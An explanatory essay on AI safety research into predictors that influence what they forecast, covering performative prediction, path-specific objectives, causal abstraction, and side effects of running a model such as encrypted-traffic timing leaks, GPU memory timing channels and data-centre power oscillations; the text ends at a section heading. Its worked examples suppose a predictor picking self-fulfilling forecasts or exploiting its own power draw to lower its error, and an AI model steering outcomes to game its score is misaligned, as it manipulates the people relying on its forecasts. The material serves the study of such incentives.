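# Where a predictor's output ends: the output variable in a causal model and the physical process that computes it

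## What does it mean to cut a predictor's influence at its output?

A predictor is a system used to describe what is or will be true, not to bring anything about. Examples include a weather model, the software a power company uses to forecast tomorrow's demand, and a language model when someone asks it who will win an election. Some AI safety researchers would rather build very capable predictors than very capable agents, which are systems that choose actions to achieve a goal, because they think a machine that only answers questions has fewer ways to cause harm.

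However, people act on answers. *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams* (Everitt, Ortega and colleagues, 2019) describes a respected question-answering system that forecasts a company's bankruptcy within the week. Investors lose confidence, and the company fails because of the forecast. If the system is rewarded for answers that turn out correct, it earns as much for this forecast as for one that did not influence the outcome. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025), which proposes a non-agentic "Scientist AI", acknowledges the same difficulty. Several different predictions may each come true if announced, and a purely predictive system then in effect gets to choose among them.

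One proposed remedy is to ask for the probability of an event on the assumption that the system's output has no influence on reality, for instance because someone deletes it at once. This is an example of a cut, a rule that evaluates a predictor as if chosen variables stood at some baseline value, so that influence through them does not count. How much a cut achieves depends on exactly what it severs, and working that out requires a little of the theory of forecasting and causal models.

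### Forecasts that change what they forecast

A prediction is performative when announcing it changes the thing predicted. The survey *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) distinguishes changes that make the prediction wrong from changes that make it self-fulfilling. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Performative Prediction*, give an everyday example of each. A service that predicts light traffic on a road sends drivers onto it, which can make the prediction wrong. A platform that predicts a visitor will like a video displays it prominently, which makes a click more likely.

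Electricity demand shows the effect at several scales. Metcalf (2025), in *An Informational Nudge to Shave Peak Demand*, studied a small town-owned utility that emails customers about the next day's peak hours, and estimated that the alerts lower the load in those hours by about 0.7 megawatts, or 2 percent. New Zealand's grid operator, Transpower (2024), estimated that power saving on one cold May morning brought demand about 260 megawatts below its own forecast. In Texas, large users pay for the transmission network according to their consumption at the summer's peaks, so they have good reason to follow peak forecasts and cut back at the predicted times. According to Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Modeling Coincident Peak Pricing in Electricity Markets*, these responses have made the timing of the peak harder to forecast since 2024. In their simulations of a 2023 peak day, large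 users who reacted only to the latest conditions and had little room to shift their demand raised the peak by about 1 percent instead of lowering it.

The economist Oskar Morgenstern concluded in 1928 that feedback of this kind invalidates economic forecasting. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner recount the reply that Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, and separately Herbert Simon, gave in 1954. If the outcome is a function of the published forecast, y = R(ŷ), then a forecast comes true after publication when ŷ = R(ŷ). Such a forecast always exists when outcomes lie in a bounded range and R is continuous. For a single number, this follows from the intermediate value theorem, because the curve R starts on or above the diagonal line y = ŷ and ends on or below it, so it must meet the line somewhere. R has to be continuous because without it, there may be no such forecast. For example, if a factory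 shuts whenever the forecast reaches 100 megawatts, so that the load is 90 megawatts after any such forecast and 105 after any lower one, no forecast comes true.

*Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) strengthens the old existence result by showing that one can always find calibrated predictions efficiently, even when they shape outcomes. It adds that these predictions are not always desirable. A forecast that causes the bankruptcy it predicts, for instance, is correct but may not be a good one to make.

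### A forecast as an intervention

Causal models can describe precisely what a forecast does. *Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) follows the computer scientist Judea Pearl in defining a structural causal model, which has two kinds of variables. Exogenous variables represent everything the modeller leaves unexplained and have a probability distribution. Each endogenous variable has a function that determines its value from its direct causes and its own exogenous variable. No variable may depend on itself, directly or through other variables. A diagram of the model has an arrow from each direct cause to its effect.

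The intervention do(Y = y) replaces the function for Y with the constant y and leaves every other function unchanged. Y then no longer depends on its usual causes, while the variables downstream of Y still depend on it.

Take a utility that announces a forecast Y of tomorrow's peak load. Households cut back when the forecast is high, and on a cold day the load in megawatts is

L = 120 − 0.2Y.

Raising the forecast from 90 to 100 lowers the load from 102 to 100, which is proportionally about as large as the effect Metcalf measured. The self-consistent forecast solves Y = 120 − 0.2Y, which gives Y = 100. A utility that ignored the feedback and announced the load from the last similar day would also converge to 100. Starting from a forecast of 90, it would observe a load of 102, announce 102, observe 99.6, announce 99.6 and observe 100.08, with each error one fifth the size of the previous one.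 Hardt and Mendler-Dünner present a general theorem that repeated retraining converges if the data respond weakly enough to the model.

On mild days, the load is 108 − 0.2Y, so the self-consistent forecast is 90. Someone who sees the utility announce 90 can condition on Y = 90 and infer that the day will be mild and the load will be 90. Someone who makes the utility announce 90 performs do(Y = 90), which doesn't change the weather, so on a cold day the load is 102.

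*Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions* (2022) treats deploying a predictive model as an intervention in this sense, with a diagram of the same shape, in which the features of a case affect the outcome both directly and through the prediction. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, build the idea into the current version of the Scientist AI. Their predictor has to answer questions about what would happen if a given prediction were released, and supposing its release may change the predictor's predictions about the future but never its conclusions about the past. They also make self-consistency a condition for release. A value q passes if q = Q(y | x, do(Q̃ = q)), where Q is the predictor's probability for y given x, and Q̃ is the deployed answer to that question. This means the predictor still assigns probability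 q to y after accounting for the effects of releasing q. Several values may pass, or none, and a separate layer of software then chooses by explicit criteria that people can audit.

### Scoring against the baseline

A cut leaves out the effect of the announcement, which a self-consistent forecast takes into account. Suppose the utility's engineers pick 90 as a default forecast and, on cold days, score the predictor against the load that would follow do(Y = 90), which is 102. The table compares squared errors under the two rules.

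| Announced forecast | Load that follows | Squared error against that load | Squared error against the baseline load of 102 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 | 102 | 144 | 144 |
| 100 | 100 | 0 | 4 |
| 102 | 99.6 | 5.76 | 0 |
| 110 | 98 | 144 | 64 |

In the third column, both the forecast and its target change. In the last column, the target stays at 102 whatever the predictor forecasts, so the predictor gains nothing by influencing households and its best forecast is 102.

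With so simple a response, only one forecast comes true, so there was little to gain. There is more to gain with a richer response. Suppose the load varies randomly around its expected value with a standard deviation of 5 megawatts, and any forecast of 85 or below leads the utility to buy only 85 megawatts of power and switch off customers' water heaters to keep the load at exactly 85. Announcing 100 now has an expected squared error of 25, while announcing 85 has an error of zero because the utility holds the load there. A training process that searches for the smallest error after publication will find 85. Under the cut, announcing 85 has an expected squared error of 17² + 25 = 314, compared with 25 for announcing 102.

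Hardt and Mendler-Dünner make the difference exact by splitting a model's error after deployment into two terms. The first is its error under present conditions, and the second is the change in that error that its deployment causes. They call the first mechanism learning and the second steering. If the present conditions are those under the baseline forecast of 90, the forecast of 85 has a learning term of 314 and a steering term of −314. The cut keeps the learning term and drops the steering term.

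### The path-specific objective

Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, developed this into a general method. They start from causal influence diagrams, which are causal diagrams with special nodes for decisions and for the utility that the decision-maker maximises. An agent has an instrumental control incentive on a variable if it could obtain a different utility by choosing that variable's response separately from its action. "Incentive" here describes an objective and an environment, and doesn't imply that the machine has desires. Everitt and his co-authors proved in 2021 that a diagram with one decision permits such an incentive on X exactly when a directed path runs from the decision through X to the utility. Later work relies on this graphical test, including *MONA* (2025), which uses it to show that a short-sighted training method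 gives an agent a control incentive over the state and rewards of its current step but not over those of later steps.

In the load example, the decision is the forecast Y and the utility is the accuracy score. One arrow runs directly from Y to the score, because the score compares the forecast with the load L. Another path runs from Y through L to the score, so there is a control incentive on the load.

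The method asks designers to name a delicate state, a part of the world that is hard to write a reward for and easy to damage by deliberate action. A person's political beliefs are one of the paper's examples. The designers then choose a baseline action, written ā, and an edge-subgraph, which is the original diagram with some arrows deleted so that no path leads from the action to the delicate state. The path-specific objective measures the effect of an action, relative to ā, when the effect can travel only along the arrows that remain. Where an arrow is missing, the variable at its head behaves as though the agent had taken the baseline action. For an action a, the objective comes to

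U(a, Z_ā),

up to a constant, where Z_ā is the value the delicate state would have had under ā. (The full definition also fixes a policy for the agent's later actions, which a single forecast does not need.)

In the load example, the delicate state is household consumption, measured by L, and the baseline action is the default forecast of 90. The edge-subgraph removes the arrow from Y to L and keeps the other two. Z_ā is therefore 102, and the path-specific effect of announcing y instead of 90 is 144 − (y − 102)², which is largest at y = 102. In effect, Y is split into two copies, one fixed at 90 that the households hear and one that the predictor can vary and that is used for the score.

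Somebody has to supply the figure of 102, though, and on a day when the utility announces anything other than 90 nobody will observe it. Farquhar and colleagues suggest three ways to estimate such a quantity: simulate what would have followed from a trusted default policy, assume a rule for how the delicate state evolves by itself, or freeze it at its present value. For the utility these amount to modelling the response to a forecast of 90, taking the usual load for the weather, or reusing today's load. They regard the first as the most principled. It is also the most demanding, since it needs a good simulation of the whole system. (Counterfactual oracles take another way round, by scoring only answers that nobody reads.)

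*Maximizing a Quantity While Ignoring Effect Through Some Channel* (Taylor, 2016) formalised a forerunner of this idea. Chris Olah had suggested an AI that would, for instance, maximise its reward signal while ignoring any effect of its actions on the program that computes the reward. Taylor's version draws two actions. One determines what passes through the ignored channel, and the other determines everything else. A policy is optimal if no other policy would do better at choosing the second action while this policy chooses the first. The baseline is then the system's own behaviour instead of a default that somebody picked.

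Taylor's rule gives a different answer from Farquhar's in the load example. If the households hear y, the best report is 120 − 0.2y, which equals y only at 100, the self-consistent forecast. Taylor's rule therefore recovers the accuracy lost by using the fixed default of 90. But the old ambiguity returns in the version with the water heaters, where 85 also satisfies the rule. A fixed baseline outside the danger zone rules out 85, but the resulting forecast is slightly wrong once published.

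### Removing an incentive and removing an effect

The cut removes the arrow from Y to L in the diagram that defines the objective. This changes how the utility scores the predictor, but not what households do when they read the forecast. On a cold day the predictor reports 102, the load that would have followed the default. The utility publishes that forecast, and the load comes out at 99.6 because households respond to it.

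Farquhar and colleagues state that an agent trained on their objective may still affect the delicate state systematically, as a side effect of pursuing something else. In one of their examples, an agent is walking to a melting ice cream. The long path earns a reward of 1 and the short path earns 10, but a person is standing on the short path. An ordinary agent pushes the person into the river and takes the short path, while an agent whose objective holds the person's position fixed at "on the path" takes the long one. The agent sometimes moves at random, and if a random move puts the person in the river, this second agent takes the short path. It therefore responds to the delicate state, here the person's position, but does not use it as a means to the reward.

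Safety then also depends on what the paper calls the stability of the delicate state, meaning that actions not aimed at the state are unlikely to harm it. In one of the paper's experiments, a simulation of content recommendation, users' preferences are unstable because users grow more interested in whatever topics they see. Path-specific training slowed the drift in preferences with little loss of accuracy but did not stop it, and even a recommender that chose topics at random caused some drift. One example is enough to show that a state is unstable, but the paper describes proving stability as an open challenge.

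The load example can go wrong in the same way. Suppose a hospital postpones operations whenever the forecast exceeds 101 megawatts. A predictor scored on the actual load would forecast 100, and the operations would go ahead. The cut predictor forecasts 102 on every cold day, so the hospital postpones operations, and the load peaks at 99.6. The cut predictor has no incentive either to disturb the hospital or to avoid disturbing it, because its objective ignores all effects through the households' channel, good or bad. The diagram doesn't show whether this is acceptable, which depends on the hospital and the town.

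Cutting a predictor's influence at its output may be enough for some purposes. Many of these proposals are motivated by the fear that a capable system will search for the answer with the most useful consequences, and a predictor with no path from its answer through the world to its score has no incentive to do so. Accidental effects are usually milder than the ones a strong optimiser would pick, though they could still harm the hospital's patients.

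All of this assumes that the diagram is already given. Farquhar and colleagues list choosing its nodes among the obstacles to using their method, since it is unclear how to divide reality into variables in real settings. Taylor expected the channel to be difficult to define precisely in any practical application. Bengio and colleagues note in their 2026 paper that a predictor that is itself part of the world creates further modelling difficulties.

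The causal diagram for the load example has nodes for the weather, the forecast Y, the load and the score. In the diagram, the function that produces Y is pure mathematics, with no duration or location. An actual forecast is computed in a building over some minutes, by a computer that may well draw power from the same grid whose load it is predicting. A run is the whole physical process of computing one answer on a particular machine at a particular time. Some effects of a run reach the world through Y, and the cut deals with the incentive to use those. Effects that do not pass through Y are called run effects. A rule that holds Y at 90 does not cover them, because the diagram has no node for the machine. The question is whether the cut could be moved or changed to cover every effect of a run, and whether a safe predictor needs it to.

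## What does running a predictor do to the world besides giving its answer?

Every run of a predictor takes time, moves data through shared equipment and uses electricity. Security researchers have measured some of these effects because they threaten privacy, and grid engineers have measured others because they threaten the power supply. Neither group was studying whether a predictor could steer the world, but their measurements show how large the effects of a run can be and what they depend on. Two older experiments with electronic circuits show that a selection process can use physical effects missing from the designer's diagram.

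### Timing and network traffic

A language model produces its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and chat services usually send the tokens to the user as they appear. Encryption hides the text, but anyone who can watch the connection can still see the size and timing of each piece of data. In *Whisper Leak*, a Microsoft study, McDonald and Bar Or (2025) tested how much size and timing reveal about a conversation's topic.

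Researchers asked each of 28 commercial models 100 versions of a question about the legality of money laundering, repeating each version 100 times, and mixed in up to 11,716 unrelated questions from Quora. They then trained classifiers to recognise the money-laundering conversations from the encrypted traffic alone, and tested them on versions of the question left out of the training data. On their measure, a perfect classifier scores 100 percent and guessing scores about 50. The best classifier scored above 97 percent for 17 of the models and above 71 percent for all 28.

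A real eavesdropper would have to find a few such conversations among a great many others. McDonald and Bar Or assumed 10,000 unrelated conversations for each one about money laundering and estimated that, for 17 models, a classifier could pick out a fifth of the target conversations with no false alarms. They caution that this figure extrapolates from a much smaller test and that real traffic is messier.

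Whether sizes or arrival times revealed more depended on the service. For Mistral's large model, sizes alone were enough for a perfect score, while arrival times alone gave at most 64 percent. For Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, which sends about 18 tokens at a time, arrival times did slightly better than sizes, at 83 percent compared with 79 percent.

Packet sizes are a borderline case of an effect of running a predictor. They follow from the text of the answer, so someone drawing a causal diagram could reasonably count them as part of the output variable. Arrival times also depend on the machine. Many services use speculative decoding, in which a fast procedure drafts several tokens at once and the main model keeps those that pass a check, so easy passages come out faster than hard ones. The survey *Deep Learning Latency Attacks and Defenses* (2026) reports that researchers used the resulting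 patterns to identify queries with over 90 percent accuracy, though it notes that packet sizes also contributed. An observer can also learn something about a prediction from the total response time, without reading the prediction. In earlier work that McDonald and Bar Or review, the number of tokens in an answer, and therefore the time it took, varied with the category that a model assigned to its input.

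These signals all travel along the connection that delivers the answer, but *A Footprint-Sensitive Cross-GPU Timing Channel Through the Shared Host Memory Subsystem* (2026) describes one that does not. In its experiments, a language model ran on one GPU, the type of chip that does most AI computing, and kept part of its data in the computer's main memory. A separate program on another GPU in the same computer measured delays in the memory that the two shared. From these delays, the researchers could tell when the model was generating text and, for five models from three families, roughly how long each answer was. They could also infer whether the model had refused a request. The length estimates worked only where the researchers could cleanly separate one answer from the next, and they do not claim that their method beats simpler ways of tracking activity. Nobody sent the second program the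 answer or any other data, so a causal diagram in which the answer affects only the people who read it omits this path.

Other effects of running a predictor begin before it produces an answer. Some models that accept images first divide each one into a grid whose layout depends on the image's aspect ratio. *Shape and Substance* (2026) ran such models on a local computer with 250 synthetic images for each aspect ratio and found that processing time depended on the aspect ratio.

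A run can also affect later runs. Language-model services often store intermediate results from one prompt and reuse them when another prompt begins with the same text, which makes the later reply faster. *Mirage* (2026) proposes to hide the speedup from users by keeping the stored results but delaying the reply until a fresh calculation might have finished. If the added delays follow the right distribution, a user who sees only the timing can't tell whether the service reused stored results. The machine still does less work than it would without them, so it presumably uses less electricity.

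Defences against traffic analysis have had partial success. McDonald and Bar Or tried three of them on GPT-4o mini, where defences worked unusually badly. Padding the data with random text lowered the classifier's score from 97.5 to 92.9 percent. Sending tokens in groups of five lowered it from 98.2 to 94.8 percent, and inserting dummy packets lowered it from 98.1 to 93.3 percent but typically doubled or tripled the traffic. For most of the other models they tested, groups of five removed most of the risk. *NetEcho* (2025) explains that grouping may still leak information because the groups arrive at steady intervals and their sizes reflect the lengths of the tokens inside. Sending packets of a fixed size at a fixed rate would give stronger protection, but would considerably increase bandwidth use and delay.

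These studies are about privacy, but they matter for a cut at the output because they show that the content of an answer changes physical quantities that people and programs other than its reader can detect. None of them suggests that a model changes its timing in order to influence anyone, and an eavesdropper who learns the topic of a conversation learns about the user but does not receive a forecast.

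### Electric power

A single computer has little effect on the grid that powers it, but a large AI data centre has a significant one, and its power demand can change very quickly.

In *Power Stabilization for AI Training Datacenters*, Choukse, Warrier and colleagues (2025) at Microsoft, OpenAI and NVIDIA use measurements from a large training job to explain why a datacenter's power demand swings. During training, tens of thousands of GPUs work in lockstep. In each step, every GPU first processes its own share of the data, drawing close to its maximum power. The GPUs then exchange results, and their consumption falls close to the idle level. Because they do this together, the whole building's power demand rises and falls with them, and in the largest jobs the swings can reach tens or hundreds of megawatts.

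The frequency of the fluctuations matters as well as their size. Most of the variation in these measurements lay between 0.2 and 3 cycles per second, and power grids have natural frequencies in the same range. Regions at opposite ends of long transmission lines can oscillate against each other at less than 1 cycle per second, and neighbouring generators at about 1 to 2.5. A load that varies at one of these frequencies can build up an oscillation, much as small, well-timed pushes build up the motion of a swing. Choukse and colleagues cite an incident from January 2019 in which a faulty generating unit in Florida, with a varying output of about 200 megawatts, set off oscillations that stopped only when operators disconnected it. The incident caused no serious disruption, but they warn that the synchronised part of a large training job could be much bigger.

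Ko and Zhu (2025) simulated the same danger on two standard test grids and concluded that periodic AI loads can amplify oscillations both locally and between regions. *Measurement Adequacy for Monitoring Data Center Oscillations* (2026), a report from PNNL, a US national laboratory, likewise concludes that training centres can cause sustained oscillations over a wide range of frequencies.

Field measurements are more mixed. In July 2025, shortly after a transmission line went out of service, operators at the American utility Dominion Energy noticed power swings of 10 to 15 megawatts on another line. The swings set off overload alarms and looked like the start of an instability. Mishra, Pudasaini and colleagues (2026), in *Discerning Real-World Data Center Load Behavior*, traced them to a 100-megawatt data centre whose demand rose and fell every two and a half seconds. Its demand had followed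 the same pattern before the outage, but the outage forced its power onto a single line, where the swings became conspicuous. The four generators at the nearest power station, a 700-megawatt plant, showed no response, because the wider network spread the swings over many lines and transformers.

Mishra and colleagues then examined about a year of recordings and found that the data centre's rhythm had changed several times. It began at 0.7 cycles per second, was most often at 0.2, and reached 0.4 only after nearly a year. Their study relies on electrical measurements and doesn't identify the computing jobs behind each pattern. Even so, it shows that a data centre's ordinary work can affect the grid in a way that experienced operators mistake for something else, and that the effect can fade to almost nothing a short distance away.

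NERC, the body responsible for grid reliability in North America, describes oscillations from large loads as an observed risk in its guideline *Risk Mitigation for Emerging Large Loads* (2026). It warns that they can develop within seconds, leaving operators little or no time to respond. It adds that highly variable loads are difficult to forecast even minutes ahead, so the computers that run a load forecaster could themselves make the load harder to forecast. In May 2026 NERC also issued an alert, *Computational Load Modeling, Studies, Instrumentation, Commissioning, Operations, Protection, and Control* (2026), which sets out seven actions for grid companies, none of them mandatory. One is to find out what each data centre will compute, such as training AI models, running finished ones or mining cryptocurrency, because the electrical behaviour may differ.

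*Handling AI power fluctuations at the root cause* (2026), from the data-centre advisory organisation Uptime Institute, attributes the repeated power swings to training and notes that inference, the running of a finished model, does not produce similar patterns. A predictor answering a question is performing inference. This still uses electricity, but a busy service handles many unrelated requests that start at different times, so their power demands probably average out. The largest power effects therefore come from training a predictor, and none of these studies measures the effect of a single answer on a grid.

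Some disturbances from data centres have little to do with computation. Henry's *Large Load Risk* describes how a fault on a transmission line on 22 July 2026 led numerous data centres in Northern Virginia to switch to backup power. About 3,000 megawatts of demand suddenly left the grid, and the frequency jumped across the whole Eastern Interconnection, which serves most of eastern North America. The cause was the way these buildings protect their power supply, regardless of what their computers were calculating.

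Engineers can smooth the swings in power draw from training by making GPUs do extra work whenever the real work slackens, but this increases another effect of the run, its total energy use. Choukse and colleagues simulated this method with a floor at 90 percent of the chips' rated power and found that the job used 10.5 percent more energy. Batteries in the server racks waste less energy, since they charge while demand is low and discharge while it is high, but they require extra equipment.

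### Circuits evolved on real hardware

Nobody in these studies selected a system for its physical side effects. In the 1990s, Adrian Thompson of the University of Sussex ran an experiment designed to let selection use them.

*An Evolved Circuit, Intrinsic in Silicon, Entwined with Physics* (Thompson, 1997) describes the search for a circuit that could tell a tone at 1,000 cycles per second from one at 10,000. The circuit had to fit into 100 cells in the corner of a reconfigurable chip, which a computer can rewire by loading a string of bits, in this case 1,800. It had no clock or other outside source of timing. A signal passes through a cell in a few billionths of a second, while even the faster tone takes a ten-thousandth of a second to repeat, and many people thought the task was impossible.

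A program started with 50 random strings and loaded each into the real chip. For each one, it played ten half-second bursts of tone in random order and scored the string solely by how much the average voltage at the output pin differed between the two tones. It then made the next generation by copying the highest-scoring string and by recombining and mutating others, favouring those with high scores. After about 4,100 generations, the best circuit produced a steady 5 volts for one tone and 0 for the other.

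To find out how the circuit worked, Thompson traced every wired path to the output and found that about half of the cells were not on any of them. He then looked for the largest set of cells that he could clamp, or hold at a constant 0 or 1, without harming performance. A clamp is a physical version of the intervention do(X = x). Several of the cells that he could not safely clamp had no wired path to the output. Clamping them caused unwanted pulses or delays, although the wiring diagram implied that it would make no difference. In one case it wrecked the circuit's performance, even though no other cell used the clamped signal as an input. Thompson suggested that these cells affected their neighbours through the power-supply wiring or electromagnetic coupling, but he did not establish which.

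Some of these influences were easy to miss, because clamping certain cells one at a time did too little harm for the automatic test to detect. The damage became noticeable only once Thompson had clamped them all. The circuit also depended on its surroundings. It worked across the 10-degree temperature range in which it had evolved, but made mistakes when he heated the chip with a light bulb or opened the laboratory windows on a cool evening. When he loaded the same string into another part of the chip, the circuit's score fell by about 7 percent.

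A few years later, a similar experiment produced a radio. *The Evolved Radio and its Implications* (Bird and Layzell, 2002) describes attempts to evolve an oscillator, a circuit that generates a regularly repeating signal, at 25,000 cycles per second from ten transistors on a board of programmable switches. Circuits scored higher for a steady frequency close to the target, but also for a strong output of any kind, even noise, because random networks of transistors almost never oscillate and the search needed a starting point.

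Ten of the 20 runs produced an oscillator within 1 percent of the target frequency. Some other circuits also scored well, but an oscilloscope showed that their signals were weak and fluctuated rapidly. Bird and Layzell concluded that these circuits were amplifying radio waves from nearby computers, which were stable enough during each two-millisecond measurement to earn a good score. The copper tracks on the circuit board acted as an aerial. Such an aerial needs an input with very high electrical resistance. The output voltage rose when somebody brought a hand close to the circuit, which supported the diagnosis.

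Other circuits from this work relied on the laboratory in different ways. Some worked only while an oscilloscope was attached, because it provided a path to ground. They also worked in a simulation that replaced the oscilloscope with a resistor, which confirmed the explanation. Others stopped oscillating when somebody unplugged a soldering iron on a nearby bench.

In both experiments, the program compared candidates by measuring a voltage on a physical device. Any interaction that improved the measured voltage improved the score, whether or not the experimenters had thought of it. Bird and Layzell argue that a simulation would have ruled out the radio, because whoever writes a simulation must decide in advance how the surroundings can affect the circuit. They simulated their oscillators with all the stray capacitance they expected in the real board, and the simulated circuits didn't oscillate.

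The parallel with a predictor is limited. These interactions affected the circuit's output, whereas a run effect affects the outside world, and neither experiment shows a trained predictor using either kind of effect. Conventional digital design also suppresses such effects. Thompson explains that engineers divide a system into parts and restrict how the parts may interact, for example with a clock, so that small physical variations don't change the result. When the score comes from stored data, as in training on a fixed dataset, stray heat or radio noise ordinarily can't improve it. The parallel would be much closer if somebody scored candidate predictors against a measurement that their own computers could disturb, such as the load on the grid that powers them.

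### What run effects depend on

Run effects can be sorted by what makes them vary.

| Varies with | Examples |
|---|---|
| The answer | Sizes of encrypted packets, if these count as run effects; memory delays that follow the answer's length |
| The input | Time needed to divide up a picture; stored results that speed up later replies |
| Only the fact of running | Memory activity that distinguishes a busy machine from an idle one; the power that a machine draws whatever it calculates, and the resulting heat |

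Some effects belong in more than one row. The speed of speculative decoding, for example, depends on both the question and the answer.

The load example shows why the sorting matters for a cut. Suppose that on a cold day the utility tells households the forecast is 90, whatever the predictor actually forecasts. The real forecast goes only to the scoring program, which compares it with the metered load. Without the power drawn by the predictor's computers, the meter would show 102.

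If every run adds 1 megawatt to the peak, the meter shows 103 for every forecast, so the best forecast is 103 and the choice of answer does not affect the target. The extra power may also depend on the input, for instance because complicated weather data take longer to process. The target then differs from day to day, but on any given day it is still the same for every forecast.

Effects that vary with the answer bring back the original problem of having more than one self-fulfilling forecast to choose from. Suppose the predictor writes a longer justification for a high forecast, so that a run adds 1 megawatt to the load when the forecast is below 104 and 3 megawatts when it is 104 or more. A forecast of 103 then leads to a load of 103, and a forecast of 105 leads to a load of 105, so both have zero error. Households heard 90 in each case, so the loads differ only because of the electricity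 the predictor uses. A single forecast would not really use this much electricity, but smaller amounts can have the same effect.

This reasoning compares different answers from one fixed predictor, while training compares different predictors, which can give the same answer by different calculations. Suppose the load again varies randomly with a standard deviation of 5 megawatts, so even the best forecast has an expected squared error of 25. Two predictors make the same forecast and use the same power on average, but one happens to work its computers hardest when households are using less than expected. If that reduces the standard deviation of the total load to 4, its expected squared error falls to 16. A training process that scored both against the meter would favour that predictor, although its run effects do not depend on its answer and its forecast is no better.

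## Which physical change does "set the output to this value" name?

In the load example, the output variable Y is a single number, stored as a pattern of voltages in a memory chip in the utility's building after being computed over some minutes on particular processors. Horsman (2018), in *Abstraction/Representation Theory for Heterotic Physical Computing*, describes the connection between a machine and its abstract description as representation, as when a switch with two settings represents a binary digit. The description is faithful if reading off the machine's starting state and doing the calculation on paper gives the same result, within a margin of error, as letting the machine run and reading off its final state.

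This comparison involves only the answers, so two computers that add 1 and 2 and get 3 pass equally well, even if one uses five times as much electricity. Programmers rely on this because it lets them write software without thinking about voltages. But it also means that many different physical events fit the instruction do(Y = 100).

*Causal Consistency of Structural Equation Models* (Rubenstein, Weichwald and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a variable that records whether a light bulb is giving light. Somebody can set it to "off" by flipping the switch or by removing the bulb. The bulb gives no light either way, but the next person can turn it back on at the switch only if the bulb is still in place. Causal abstraction, the theory of how a detailed causal model relates to a coarser one that preserves the effects of interventions, provides a way to decide when such differences matter.

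### When a coarse model matches a detailed one

Rubenstein and colleagues introduced the basic test, and Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, give a more general version. Call the detailed model Low and the coarse one High. Run(Low) is the solution of the detailed model, which somebody finds by working out each variable from its causes in order. A map τ translates states of the detailed model into states of the coarse one, and a map ω does the same for interventions. The pair is an exact transformation if

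τ(Run(Low_i)) = Run(High_ω(i))

for every detailed intervention i that ω covers. On the left, a modeller intervenes in the detailed model, solves it and summarises the result. On the right, the modeller summarises the intervention first and then solves the coarse model. For a heated gas, this amounts to comparing a calculation that follows every molecule with one that uses only temperature and pressure.

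The map ω must also preserve order. If one intervention includes another, as removing two bulbs includes removing the first, its coarse version must include the other's. Rubenstein and colleagues show that without this condition, a coarse model could fit all the probabilities and still represent an untouched system as one under intervention.

Beckers and Halpern (2018), in *Abstracting Causal Models*, object that exact transformations are too easy to find. If the only permitted intervention is to do nothing, and each model has just one possible set of background conditions, then two unrelated models are exact transformations of each other. They tighten the definition in stages and end with constructive abstraction, in which the modeller sorts the detailed variables into groups, one for each coarse variable, and may leave some out. The value of each coarse variable depends only on its own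 group.

One of their examples of grouping has two advertisements and 99 voters, split into three groups of 33 whose members respond to the advertisements in the same way. The coarse model keeps only each group's total and the winner. It can represent the effect of running an advertisement, but changing one person's vote has no clear counterpart in it.

Geiger and colleagues use these ideas to define when a physical system implements a computation. The computation must be a constructive abstraction of the system, possibly after a reversible change of variables. This change is often necessary for trained neural networks. In a network that had learned to judge whether two pairs of objects show the same relation, researchers found no groups of units that matched the steps of the expected algorithm. They found a match once they rotated the mathematical space that describes the units' activity.

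Looser definitions let almost any object count as running any program. The philosopher Hilary Putnam made this argument against a definition that requires only that some mapping match the object's states and transitions to the program's. *Physical Computing* (Dehghani and Caterina, 2023) calls this definition the simple mapping account. Ordinary objects have so many microscopic states that a suitable mapping always exists. David Chalmers replied that the states of a computation have parts, and that each part must correspond to a separate part of the object, with matching causal relations between the parts.

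Even this may be too loose. Geiger and colleagues discuss a 2025 theorem by Sutter and co-authors, which shows that if any reversible change of variables is allowed, however contrived, a network implements every algorithm for a task under mild assumptions, including that the network is large enough and solves the task. The problem is less serious for a predictor's answer, because people have already agreed which digits on which screen count as the forecast. That agreement fixes what Y is without specifying how the digits are produced.

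Another limitation is that the test compares two models and never involves the machine itself. As Geiger and colleagues acknowledge, any precise claim that an object implements a computation has to start from a mathematical model of the object. An engineer who models a processor as a network of logic gates, with no variable for electric power, may find that the processor implements the forecasting program perfectly, since the model of the program has no such variable either.

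### One forecast, two loads

Suppose the predictor's computers draw power from the grid whose load they forecast. Call their draw R, and let it be 1 megawatt for a short run and 5 for a long one. (As before, these figures are far too large for a single forecast.) On a cold day the load is now

L = 120 − 0.2Y + R.

| How the forecast is produced | R | Load if households hear 100 | Load if households hear 90 |
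|---|---|---|---|
| Somebody types it in, with no run | 0 | 100 | 102 |
| Short run | 1 | 101 | 103 |
| Long run | 5 | 105 | 107 |

The earlier equation, L = 120 − 0.2Y, is correct only in the first row, where nobody computes the forecast on this grid.

The coarse model has only Y and L, so do(Y = 100) can give only one load. In the detailed model, a short run that ends in 100 gives a load of 101, and a long run that ends in 100 gives a load of 105. No equation for the coarse model can match both loads, so the coarse model is not an exact transformation of the detailed one.

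Xia and Bareinboim (2025), in *Causal Abstraction Inference under Lossy Representations*, call the requirement that fails here the abstract invariance condition. It allows two detailed values to share a coarse value only if they have the same downstream effects. Xia and Bareinboim note that researchers generally assume the condition holds whenever they simplify a model, but can rarely verify it because they don't have the true detailed model.

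Whether a transformation is exact also depends on which interventions the modeller allows, as Rubenstein and colleagues stress. The equation L = 121 − 0.2Y is exact if the utility allows only short runs, and L = 125 − 0.2Y is exact if it allows only long ones. The utility could also make the computers do useless work after a short calculation, so that every run draws 5 megawatts. The load would then depend on the forecast alone, though this would waste electricity.

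Without such a measure, the cut at Y does not remove the effect of the computers' electricity use. Holding Y at the baseline of 90 fixes what households hear, but the load is 103 megawatts after a short run and 107 after a long one. If the utility scores the predictor against the metered load, either figure can be a self-fulfilling forecast, as in the earlier example of the predictor that wrote longer justifications. The utility could instead score against a simulated load of 102 that leaves out the computers, as a path-specific objective with this diagram would. The predictor would then gain nothing from R, but the simulated load would be 1 or 5 megawatts too low, and the computers would still change the real load.

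### Producing a forecast and overwriting it

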